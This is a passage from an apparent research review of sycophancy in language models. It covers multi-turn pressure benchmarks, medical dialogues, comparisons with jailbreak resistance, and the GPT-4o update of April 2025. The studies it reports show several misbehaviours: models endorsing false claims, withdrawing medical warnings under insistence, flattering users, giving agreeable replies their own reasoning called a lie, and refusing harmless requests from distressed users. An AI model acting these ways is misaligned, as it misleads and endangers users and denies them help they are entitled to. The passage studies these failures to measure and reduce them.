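turn of flip = the smallest t for which yₜ = 0, or 5 if the model never gives way

number of flips = how many times yₜ differs from yₜ₋₁

Suppose a model warns the sertraline user twice, says they can stop, warns them again and then says again that they can stop. Its replies score 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, so the turn of flip is 2 and the number of flips is 3. A firm model has a high turn of flip and a low number of flips.

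Hong and colleagues averaged these scores over all conversations for each of 17 models. The results depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o had an average turn of flip of 4.67 in debates, 2.92 with false premises and 1.23 with stereotypes. However, a model that is wrong before the user applies any pressure gets a turn of flip of 0, so GPT-4o's low score for stereotypes may be partly due to not noticing them.

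If human feedback teaches models to please, as Meincke and colleagues suspect, a model should yield more after its training as an assistant than before. Hong and colleagues compared six models before this training (the base version) and after it, counting only debates in which the first reply took the assigned side. After one plain disagreement, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B held its side in 94% of debates and the assistant version in 45%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 71% and 15%. Larger models showed almost no such drop, and the assistant version of Qwen-2.5-72B was firmer than its base version. Base models may also be partly less firm than they appear. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that its base model often got stuck repeating one reply, which the judge counted as holding its position.

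Models sometimes have good reason to change sides. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that SYCON-Bench does not separate such changes from giving in. In their example, a team lead wants the model to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep saying that nobody has shown intent if the lead merely insists, but it should change its view if the lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. Pulipaka and colleagues also score separately whether a model acknowledges the user's feelings, because otherwise a model could improve its sycophancy score by becoming cold. The eight models they tested tended to yield under sustained pressure, or to turn dismissive when told to put accuracy first.

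### What repetition does without rhetoric

The most detailed study of what makes models yield is *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026). They gave eight models, each from a different developer, the same 200 questions, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The user first asks each question neutrally, then pushes a particular answer three times, more directly each time. For questions with a known answer, the pushed answer is wrong.

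Each conversation has 13 versions. In one, the user just repeats the pushed answer. In the other 12, the user adds a sentence before repeating it. The added sentence is either a fallacious argument (the user claims expertise, says that everyone agrees, or says they have already spent months acting on the belief) or a statement of emotion, such as hopelessness. Two other models graded all 103,939 replies. The main measure is how often the last reply endorses the pushed answer, excluding conversations in which the model endorsed it from the start. The table gives this rate for the main kinds of question, averaged over all eight models and all 13 versions.

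| Kind of question | Example of what the user pushes | Endorsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | Water boils at 110 °C | 1.3% |
| Easy logic puzzles | An answer that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| Hard logic puzzles | An answer that only 4 to 16 clues together rule out | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantities | An exact number of stars in a little-studied galaxy | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | One side of the abortion debate | 13.1% |
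| Personal choices | A warm bath rather than a slow walk | 77.0% |

Repetition alone led to endorsement in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% when the user added a fallacious argument and 13.2% when the user added emotion. When Yang and colleagues compared the versions within the same model and question, fallacies lowered the rate by 3.6 percentage points and emotion by 3.2. They also measured how much worse a statistical model predicted endorsement without each factor. The full model scored 0.523. Leaving out the kind of question lowered its score by 0.485, leaving out which language model was answering lowered it by 0.139, and leaving out the type of pressure lowered it by 0.009.

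Results varied somewhat by tactic. Claims that everyone agrees (17.4%), appeals to time already spent (16.5%) and claims of expertise (15.9%) did slightly better than repetition. Ultimatums and arguments that the answer must be true because so much depends on it did clearly worse, at about 9%. A rough test that treats the conversations as independent suggests that even the lead for claims that everyone agrees could be chance. Authority had a large effect in the Wharton pilot, but here it added less than one percentage point over repetition. The models and tasks are very different, but a general susceptibility to authority should have shown up in both.

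Two features of the design limit what these results show. Every version contains the repeated claim, so the experiment measures only what rhetoric adds to repetition. Also, by the published rates, more than half of all endorsements concern personal choices, such as whether to spend the evening in the bath or on a walk. The user's preference is a good reason to recommend one option in these cases, so a model that goes along with it has hardly capitulated, and it has not given up anything that protects the user.

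In the 2,453 conversations that ended in endorsement, the model began endorsing in its reply to the first push in 84.0% of cases, the second in 9.3% and the last in 6.6%. For personal choices, at least 92% of every model's endorsements began at the first push. This timing is also surprising if the pressure works by wearing the model down. In short conversations, most of the effect comes from the user's first confident statement, and repeating it adds fairly little.

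### Giving up an answer and never having one

Yang and colleagues divide yielding on the puzzles into two kinds. A model "flips" if it adopts the user's wrong answer to a puzzle it can reliably solve, and "defers" if it does so on a puzzle it cannot solve. They judged whether a model could solve a puzzle from its first answers to the same puzzle in the other 12 conversations. They called the puzzle solvable for that model if at least 80% of those answers were right, and unsolvable if at most 20% were.

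On the hard puzzles, models flipped in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) and deferred in 114 of 321 (35.5%). Most of the cases that a simple count would include as sycophancy were therefore models with no answer of their own following a user who sounded sure. This fits Shapira and colleagues' account, in which models give too much weight to claims in the prompt, better than the idea that models wish to please.

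Deference should disappear if the model can work out the answer, and it did when Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with reasoning at its maximum. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1% of the hard puzzles on its first answer, up from 24.4%, and its rate of adopting the user's answer fell from 12.5% to zero. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.2% to zero. On personal choices, where there is nothing to work out, Luna endorsed the user's preference almost as often as before (89.6%, down from 91.0%), but Sonnet 5 did so less often (25.2%, down from 44.2%).

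Reasoning helps less reliably outside puzzles. Joy and Farhan enabled or increased it for four models in their medical dialogues. This delayed the first unsafe agreement by an average of 1.8 turns for GPT-OSS-20B, but by less than half a turn for Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Phi-4-Mini gave way 0.4 turns sooner. Reaching the right answer may not be enough to stop a model from giving in during such conversations. Tang and colleagues read the reasoning of four models at the moment each gave in and found the correct position still there in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning identified agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed without one.

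### Users who do not stop

Three pushes are few for a determined person. Tang and colleagues had a language model play a user who is sure of a mistaken belief, never concedes and brings a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions with false premises and 100 that assume a stereotype, and counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false belief outright. The false-premise figures include the 2% to 8% of questions, depending on the model, that these models already got wrong in their first answer.

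| Model | False premises, by turn 5 | False premises, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A model that resists the first challenge may therefore still give way by the twentieth. This seems to contradict the finding that most yielding starts at once, but Yang and colleagues' user repeats a script, while this one responds to what the model has just said. The difference matters even in short conversations. On the false premises, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of conversations when the user adapted and in only 20% when the user followed the SYCON-Bench script. Because the adaptive user always has a new argument, the experiment cannot show whether 25 turns of bare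 repetition would be as effective.

Emotional appeals also look much more effective than the other tactics in this study. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of the turns in which the user appealed to emotion, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, 21.6% for plain pushback and 20.0% for faulty logic. However, the simulated user chose its tactics after reading the model's replies. If it tended to appeal to emotion when the model was already starting to give way, those appeals would look effective even if they had no effect.

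*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by assigning the tactics. Simulated patients asked 19 models, each playing an emergency doctor, for a brain scan, antibiotics or opioids that medical guidelines advised against. The models' instructions included the guidelines. Each patient used one of five tactics for ten exchanges: expressing fear, telling stories about other people's treatment, insisting, confidently asserting that the matter was already settled, or citing supposed research. The models gave in to all five at nearly the same rate, between 35.1% and 39.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With 285 conversations per tactic, the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but not one as large as the gap for emotion in Tang and colleagues' figures. The rate varied much more between models, from 0% for two of them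 to 100% for at least one.

These patients all adapted to the doctor's replies and never accepted a refusal. Together with Yang and colleagues' results, this suggests that the choice of tactic matters less than whether the user states a clear wish and keeps returning to it. In the persuasion attacks, by contrast, compliance could rise by anything from a few points to nearly a hundred, depending on the technique.

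Flattery is almost absent from this research. None of Yang and colleagues' 13 versions compliments the model, nor do any of the five tactics that Peng and colleagues assigned. Wang and colleagues added praise to harmful requests, but combined it with an explicit demand for a direct answer. The liking condition in the Wharton study may still be the clearest test of praise, and it had one of the smallest effects in that study. The common belief that compliments make models give way has little experimental support so far, mainly because few people have tested it.

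### When giving way can hurt someone

Most of the positions tested in these experiments protect nobody, such as where a pet belongs in a logic puzzle, but a model that drops a medical warning may injure the user. In *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*), Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on requests that make no medical sense, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand name for acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly.

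The user in this study applies no pressure. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still wrote the false information for all 50 pairs of names, and Llama3-8B did so for 47. Llama3-70B, the most resistant, rejected 21 of the requests. All five models are now old, but how their behavior changed is still informative. When the prompt included permission to reject a request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of 50 and GPT-4 rejected 32. When it also included a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs, each rejected 47 and gave the right reason. The models had the knowledge but did not tend to check the request against it by default.

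Chen and colleagues then trained two of the models on 300 nonsensical drug requests paired with suitable rejections. GPT-4o mini's rejection rate on cancer drugs, which were not in the training set, rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's rose from 30% to 99%. Both also became better at rejecting similar confusions about singers, writers and places. However, the trained models were sometimes too cautious. GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests, and Llama3-8B with only 12.

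In one of Joy and Farhan's dialogues, a patient believes that two names for acetaminophen refer to different drugs, which is dangerous because the patient might take a full dose of each. GPT-OSS-120B, which had been instructed not to be sycophantic, gave safe answers for three turns, then agreed with the patient after the patient cited outside evidence and demanded agreement. Across all 20 models, such an instruction lowered the share of unsafe answers from 58.0% to 43.9%.

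By contrast, models rarely changed their answers about simple clinical facts under pressure in Yang and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was tested in both studies, ended up endorsing a false fact in 3.1% of those conversations, but it agreed with the patient's unsafe belief in 66.1% of its answers in Joy and Farhan's medical dialogues. A model's score on factual questions is evidently a poor guide to whether it will keep its advice when a patient describes their own case. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because Joy and Farhan counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief, even if it also included a warning.

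Models resist pressure better when the harm is easy to recognize. Peng and colleagues' simulated doctors agreed to 44.0% of requests for a scan and 37.9% of requests for antibiotics, but only 27.2% of requests for opioids. In the medical dialogues, models gave way less often to patients who demanded medication than to patients who played down symptoms that needed urgent care. In both cases, the request that looks more dangerous is for a drug. Refusal training covers such requests, but a patient who would rather stay at home is not asking for anything that sounds forbidden. Tang and colleagues suggest that models are firmer on stereotypes for a similar reason, because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes but have no comparable training for standing by a fact. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in everyday choices, where models reversed themselves in 13% of responses about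 health but 32% of responses about relationships.

An experiment with users who describe their own bad behavior supports the same conclusion. For *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 192 messages in which a user describes doing something manipulative, self-important or callous and asks the model to confirm that it was fine. The messages draw on the "dark triad" of personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and have three levels of severity. The users do not ask for help with a harmful act, so the model has no harmful request to refuse, and they do not push back on its answers.

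Four models corrected the user in 90.4% of replies and encouraged the behavior in 3.8%. Nearly all the encouragement came from the two open models. Qwen3-Next corrected every one of the most severe messages but encouraged the user in 23.4% of the mildest ones. In one of these, a user tells their parents about a sibling's risky finances and a sister's impulsive spending, and feels it is only natural to be trusted more as a result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that the user was placing themselves above their siblings, while Qwen called the behavior healthy and mature. Mild cases are the hardest to judge, so some replies that Henestrosa and colleagues count as encouragement may be defensible.

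If everyday pressure mainly succeeds in cases that refusal training does not cover, many of these failures may not involve a weakened refusal, because the model was never trained to refuse in those cases. That would suggest that persuasion-based jailbreaks and everyday pressure exploit separate failures rather than a single tendency to give way, although it leaves open what happens when a user presses a model that has already refused.

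### Distress that makes models less helpful

*EmoRSS* (2026) reports that emotional appeals made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B less compliant with harmless requests. If the models had a general tendency to accommodate, we would expect the appeals to make them more compliant. Miao, Ma and colleagues took 512 harmful and harmless requests from four publicly available safety tests and put a first-person statement of distress before each one, leaving the request itself unchanged. They used half of the requests to develop their method and the other half to check it.

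Distress raised the share of harmless requests that got no useful answer from 18.2% to 21.4% for Llama and from 5.7% to 22.9% for Qwen. The change for Llama amounts to only a handful of the 128 harmless requests in the test half. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero for Llama and rose to just 0.5% for Qwen. In one example, the user asked how to write a story that resembles a deception. Llama listed steps when the user claimed to feel calm, but declined and suggested talking to a mental health professional when the user claimed to be deeply distressed.

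Miao and colleagues also measured the models' activations. Distress shifted the activations for harmless requests slightly along the refusal direction, by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, and barely shifted those for harmful requests. Reversing this shift did little to restore useful answers to harmless requests. Miao and colleagues got better results by measuring how distress changed 32 sparse autoencoder features related to refusal, then subtracting 10 to 20 times that change. This cut the share of harmless requests without a useful answer to 7.3% in both models, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero for Llama and rose to 2.1% for Qwen.

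Unlike a user who begs, the user in this setup only reports being upset and never says that the model should help because of it. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work in which stressful text made models more willing to help with harmful requests, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the model, the request and what the emotion seems to call for. Yang and colleagues saw a related effect in Claude Sonnet 5. When the user claimed to feel joyful at the first push and worried at the second, the share of its replies endorsing the user's personal choice dropped from 85% to 30%. When the user had been in despair all along, 72% of replies to the second push still endorsed the choice.

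An unhelpful reply to a distressed user does not always mean that the model judged the request harmful. Miao and colleagues count any reply without a substantive answer, including one that offers comfort and ignores the question. A comforting reply of this kind may be a form of accommodation, in which the model responds to the user's feelings and neglects the task. A test that records only whether the user got an answer cannot distinguish this from an oversensitive safeguard.

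## The two kinds of pressure compared on the same models

The Wharton experiments measured how persuasion affected models' responses to harmful requests, while Yang and colleagues measured how insistence affected models' answers on facts, puzzles and personal choices. The two studies used different tasks and largely different models, so they cannot show whether a model that resists one kind of pressure also resists the other. Parikh (2026) comes closer to a direct test in *Conduct Under Pressure* by sending the same scripted conversations to 60 models from 13 companies.

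### Holding and folding

Each of Parikh's scenes has four user messages, which stay the same whatever the model replies. In some scenes, the user wants the model to agree with a falsehood, such as that 5 × 9 is 54. In others, the user wants it to produce something it should not, such as a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, or to approve a bad plan, such as quitting a job to day-trade.

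Parikh wrote down in advance which position the model should keep in each scene. A model "holds" if it keeps that position throughout and "folds" if it abandons the position in any reply, even if it later returns to it. Taking back a warning counts as folding. Nearly every model went through each scene twice, and six language models labeled the transcripts. Their labels agreed closely with Parikh's on a sample of 198 (a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

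Models gave way in 22% of conversations in the first three scenes, one of each kind, which Parikh had used to develop the labels. They gave way in 34% of conversations in six more scenes written as a replication.

| What the user wants | Scene | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a falsehood | Water boils at 100 °C everywhere | 12% |
| A product the model should not make | A reference letter signed in a former manager's name | 18% |
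| A product the model should not make | Five fake customer reviews | 41% |
| A product the model should not make | A methods paragraph that reports only the five study sites, out of eight, that support the claim | 7% |
| Approval of a bad plan | Leaving the last semester of nursing school to run an online shop | 83% |
| Approval of a bad plan | A five-year shop lease at three and a half times last month's revenue | 45% |

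The simple averages are 12% for falsehoods, 22% for forbidden products and 64% for bad plans. Much of the gap between the last two comes from the scoring. In the nursing-school scene, GPT-6 Sol warned the user twice. When the user asked it to just be happy for them, it said it was and apologized for focusing on the risks. Parikh counts this as folding, but points out that a reasonable person might do the same and that the model said nothing false.

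Three coders reread the plan conversations in which the model folded to see whether it had endorsed the plan or only taken back its warning. It had only taken back the warning in 87% of the folded conversations in the nursing-school scene and 40% of those in the lease scene. The model therefore endorsed the plan in about 11% of all nursing-school conversations and 27% of all lease conversations. The average of the two, 19%, is slightly below the rate for forbidden products.

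The choice of scenes also matters, because Parikh kept only those that divided a trial group of 11 models. In one discarded scene, about a loan, the user ended with an accusation, and the models never gave way in 20 trial conversations because they could deny the accusation and still keep their warning. In its replacement, the lease scene, the user ends by asking the model to believe in them, and models gave way in 12 of 20 conversations. The rates are therefore better evidence about these scripts than about the three kinds of pressure.

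Models also give way at different points in different scenes. When they wrote the doctor's note, they did so in their first reply 94% of the time, compared with 79% for the fake reviews. The user had applied barely any pressure by then, so these two scenes mostly test whether a model recognizes that it should refuse. Models that approved bad plans did so mainly in their third reply, after giving a warning. None of the scenes contains a jailbreak built from persuasion techniques, and a fake review is a much milder request than a drug synthesis.

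### Whether the same models fold in both

Parikh reports no correlation between folding in one kind of scene and folding in another, and the published rates are not enough to work it out, because it depends on which models folded where. The rates do set a limit on how high it could be. If each model either folds or holds in a scene, and shares p and q of the models fold in two scenes, with p smaller than q, the highest possible correlation is

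√[p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)]

For the methods paragraph (p = 0.07) and the nursing-school scene (q = 0.83), the correlation can reach only 0.12, even if every model that gave way in the first scene also gave way in the second. A low correlation between two such scenes would therefore be little evidence of whether they test the same weakness.

All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded in both runs of the nursing-school scene, and seven of them folded nowhere else. This could be a separate failure, or it could come from a single tendency to accommodate if that scene is the hardest to resist. A model that folds where most models hold, and holds where many fold, would be better evidence of separate failures. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to put the manager's name on the reference letter although it held in the lease and review scenes, but this happened in only one conversation, so it is weak evidence.

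The results for Meta's models suggest the opposite. These models produced the forbidden item in 46% of conversations in the relevant replication scenes, compared with 23% for all models. Producing the item counts as folding in those scenes, so their overall folding rate of 58% implies that they folded in about 70% of conversations in the other three scenes, compared with 47% for all models. They therefore gave way more often than models overall under both kinds of pressure, though there were only four Meta models.

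General capability could explain such a pattern without any shared mechanism. More capable models folded less. A model's fold rate correlated with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, at −0.64 in the first set of scenes and −0.69 in the second. If folding on forbidden products and folding on bad plans each correlated with capability at −0.65 and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at about (−0.65) × (−0.65) = 0.42. Release date could also explain the pattern, and Parikh could not separate it from capability because newer models tend to be more capable.

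Tang and colleagues also pressed the same models on both false premises and stereotypes. Their four commercial models ranked in the same order on both, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the weakest and GPT-5.6 Terra the firmest. Two rankings of four models would match by chance once in 24 times. Two versions of the small open model Olmo 3 did not follow this pattern. The version trained to reason before answering gave way on false premises about as often as the ordinary assistant version (88% versus 90% by turn 25), but much more often on stereotypes (62% versus 44%). Differences in training can evidently change one kind of resistance and leave the other nearly the same.

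### Successive Gemini, GPT and Claude models

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored sycophancy and refusal in the same responses. Keough tested eight models from three generations of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts in seven categories, including demands for praise, false claims backed by authority, and requests for help with unethical acts. Each prompt ran under three sets of instructions, for a total of 8,830 responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. High scores are bad on all three scales, so a 5 for refusal means the model did what the user asked.

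Sycophancy correlated at 0.36 with failure to refuse and at 0.40 with untruthfulness. A yes-or-no judgment of whether the model had refused explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy, partly because a model can refuse a request and still flatter the user. For example, one user wanted support for claiming 90% of their house as a home office. Before rejecting the tax claim, the model said, "I can absolutely validate the spirit of your protest." The reply counted as a refusal, but human raters gave it the worst possible score for sycophancy.

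Another reason is that many of the prompts gave the model nothing to refuse. Keough had three more models rescore 1,200 of the responses and searched the written reasoning of all four judges. The observation that the user had asked for nothing harmful appeared in 51.8% of votes on prompts seeking approval of a lifestyle choice, but in only 0.2% of votes on unethical proposals. The correlation of 0.36 therefore mixes prompts where refusal matters with prompts where it means very little. It also compares responses rather than models, so it cannot show that the models that flatter most refuse least.

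The changes between generations bear more directly on that question. The table shows how often models refused or corrected the user, averaged over all three sets of instructions.

| Prompt category | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands for praise | 90.0% | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| Unethical proposals | 95.7% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| False claims backed by authority | 97.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |

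Resistance to demands for praise and resistance to unethical proposals fell and recovered together, although resistance to demands for praise changed about four times as much. Resistance to authority kept falling while the other two recovered, which a single tendency to accommodate would not predict. But the comparison covers only three generations of models from one company, so other changes in training could explain any of these shifts.

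An instruction to put truth above agreement raised the rate of refusal or correction from 57.5% to 99.8% for demands for praise and from 84.9% to 100% for unethical proposals. Since the instruction does not mention harm, the second increase is some evidence that accommodation contributes to harmful compliance. But Keough used only adversarial prompts, so the instruction may simply have made the models object to everything.

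The link between sycophancy and refusal also depends on who rates the responses. One judge scored all three scales in a single pass, so its rating on one could have influenced its ratings on the others. On 73 responses that people also rated, the judge's sycophancy and refusal scores correlated at only 0.07, while the human raters' scores correlated at 0.71. The human raters were Keough, three family members and one other person, so their scores aren't enough to establish which correlation is right.

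The improvements in jailbreak resistance that developers report do not obviously carry over to ordinary user pressure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. But in Parikh's nursing-school scene, every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model still took back its warning. This comparison is loose because the GPT-6 models Parikh names are Sol and Luna, not Astra. Even two tests of harmful requests can give different results. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns.

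### When a change of mind is warranted

False evidence gives a model an apparent reason to change its answer, while bare insistence does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes the difference precise:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the user's message would be if the user were right as if they were wrong. Suppose a model puts the odds at 19 to 1 (95%) that patients should still stop sertraline gradually. A user who wants permission to stop at once will probably repeat the demand whether or not it is safe, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds should stay the same. Now suppose the user cites a new guideline, and such a citation is ten times as likely if the advice has changed. The odds should then fall to 1.9 to 1 (about 66%).

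The model should then check the guideline but still not tell the patient to stop, because a wrong answer could do far more harm than a short delay. The model may have good reason to change its confidence but not to drop the warning. The ratio also depends on who tends to make the claim. If attackers pose as psychiatrists as often as real psychiatrists identify themselves, the credential is no evidence that the request is legitimate.

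*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts only cases in which a model had answered correctly before the pressure began, to leave out models that follow the user because they do not know the answer. Even in these cases, models sometimes gave up the correct answer. The Qwen model was least accurate in Japanese, yet it gave up its correct answers least often in that language (10% and 25% of the time on two sets of questions) and gave way mostly in English.

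### Why rates from separate studies do not line up

Researchers often count different things as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the tests measure it accurately. Differences in the severity of the requests can be enough to make the rates incomparable. They examined one collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests that includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged only one of its ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

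The number of attempts matters as much. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests from that collection to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. This is close to the 88% that another study reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries. Studies of everyday pressure usually count single conversations, which may have from one to 25 turns. Extra turns give the user more chances to succeed, but they also add context and let the model build on its own replies, so dividing a rate by the number of turns would not correct for them.

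Judges add errors of their own. If a is the true success rate, the rate that a test reports will on average be

(share of real successes the judge detects) × a + (share of failures it miscounts) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge detects 90% of the first model's failures but also flags 30% of its safe answers, the measured failure rate is 60%. If it detects 76% of the second model's failures and flags 16% of its safe answers, the measured rate is 46%. The models look different only because the judge makes different mistakes on them. The problem is worst for harmful requests with borderline answers. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges' estimates of how often models refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance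 had a correlation of only 0.356.

### A controlled comparison

A fair test would give each model the same requests under every kind of pressure. The requests should cover harmful help, false statements and bad plans, and human raters should match them for severity beforehand. The conditions could look like this, with sertraline as the example.

| Condition | What the user adds | Should the model drop its warning? |
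|---|---|---|
| Neutral turns | Harmless conversation of the same length | No |
| Insistence | The same demand with growing irritation | No |
| Flattery or pleading | Praise for the model, or begging | No |
| Technique without evidence | A reminder that the model has already agreed to something smaller | No |
| False evidence | An invented guideline | No, though it should check |
| Real reason | A confirmed plan from the user's doctor, now at its last dose | Yes |

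The neutral turns would show how much of the effect comes from conversation length alone. The last condition, which gives the model a real reason to change its mind, is necessary because a model that never does so would otherwise get a perfect score. Researchers would have to supply that reason through a source the model can check. They would also need harmless requests to detect models that resist pressure by refusing too much.

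Every condition should allow the same number of turns and attempts, and people should check the judge's errors separately for each model and condition. Researchers could then measure how much each kind of pressure raises a model's failure rate compared with neutral turns, and test whether the two increases correlate across models after controlling for capability and release date.

Researchers would need many requests per condition, because noise weakens the observed correlation between the two tests. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as only 0.4, and researchers could mistake one shared weakness for two largely separate ones.

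### Predicting failures with ordinary users

For now, a good jailbreak score is weak evidence that a model will keep its advice when an ordinary user pushes back. Seven of OpenAI's 2026 models would have had a perfect record on Parikh's forbidden products and falsehoods, yet all seven withdrew a sensible warning as soon as the user asked them to be happy. A poor score may be more informative, since Meta's four models did badly in both kinds of scene, but four models are too few to establish a rule.

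Developers therefore need to test everyday pressure directly, using positions that matter to users and enough turns for the model to take back what it said. They also need to repeat the tests for each new model. Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onward had kept their positions in all of Parikh's conversations until Claude Opus 5.5, which gave way in three.

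## Long conversations and reports from deployed chatbots

Parikh's conversations end after four user messages, and nobody acts on the advice in them. People who confide in a chatbot may return to it for months, and some do what it tells them. Records of real use can therefore cover long histories and real harm, which scripted tests cannot. But these records have no control group, and the best-known cases drew attention because they ended badly. The companies that run the chatbots hold most of the data, so outsiders can rarely check the rates those companies publish.

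### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and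 thumbs-down buttons.

A made-up example shows how giving user feedback more weight can favor an agreeable reply over a candid one. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while the agreeable reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the rating and user feedback for 10%, the candid reply wins by 0.75 to 0.54. If the split is 60% to 40%, the agreeable reply wins by 0.66 to 0.60. OpenAI believes that the main signal had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that several changes that had each looked good separately combined to weaken it.

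The episode supports Meincke and colleagues' suspicion that human feedback teaches models to please, but the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so this was not a controlled test. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes a related finding from Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Users at first gave good ratings to the rare conversations that undermined their own ability to make decisions.

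OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The automated results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The update presumably passed them, since OpenAI released it, so a model can become clearly more sycophantic without failing tests for resistance to attackers. This is weak evidence against the idea that a single tendency to accommodate explains why models give way to both attackers and ordinary users. However, OpenAI published no jailbreak scores from before and after the update, and a model can become easier to jailbreak and still pass.

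### Measurements of sensitive conversations

In August 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Matt and Maria Raine were suing OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide in April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). OpenAI then published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about users in crisis. In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

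Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that 91% of a new GPT-5 version's responses met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability on a separate set of long conversations that it chose because models were likely to fail on them.

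These rates are hard to interpret. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so an automated score of 91% depends a good deal on whose judgment the grader is built to match. OpenAI also built its newer tests, on emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, around cases that its existing models handled badly. The score on the mental health emergency test rose from 27% to 92%. If a model's replies vary by chance, even an unchanged model will do somewhat better when retested on cases it failed, although chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a rise.

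Anthropic has published results that allow a closer comparison of short and long conversations. It tested models without the standing instructions they receive on its website. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message showing clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
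| A simulated conversation of several turns on these subjects | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| A real conversation on these subjects, begun by an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |
| A real conversation that may contain sycophancy, begun by an older model | not reported | 16.5% | 10% |

All three models handled single messages well, but their scores on conversations differed widely, so a test of single messages would have missed most of the difference between them. The longer tests also penalize a model for refusing too much or pushing helplines too insistently, so length alone does not explain the drop in scores from single messages to conversations.

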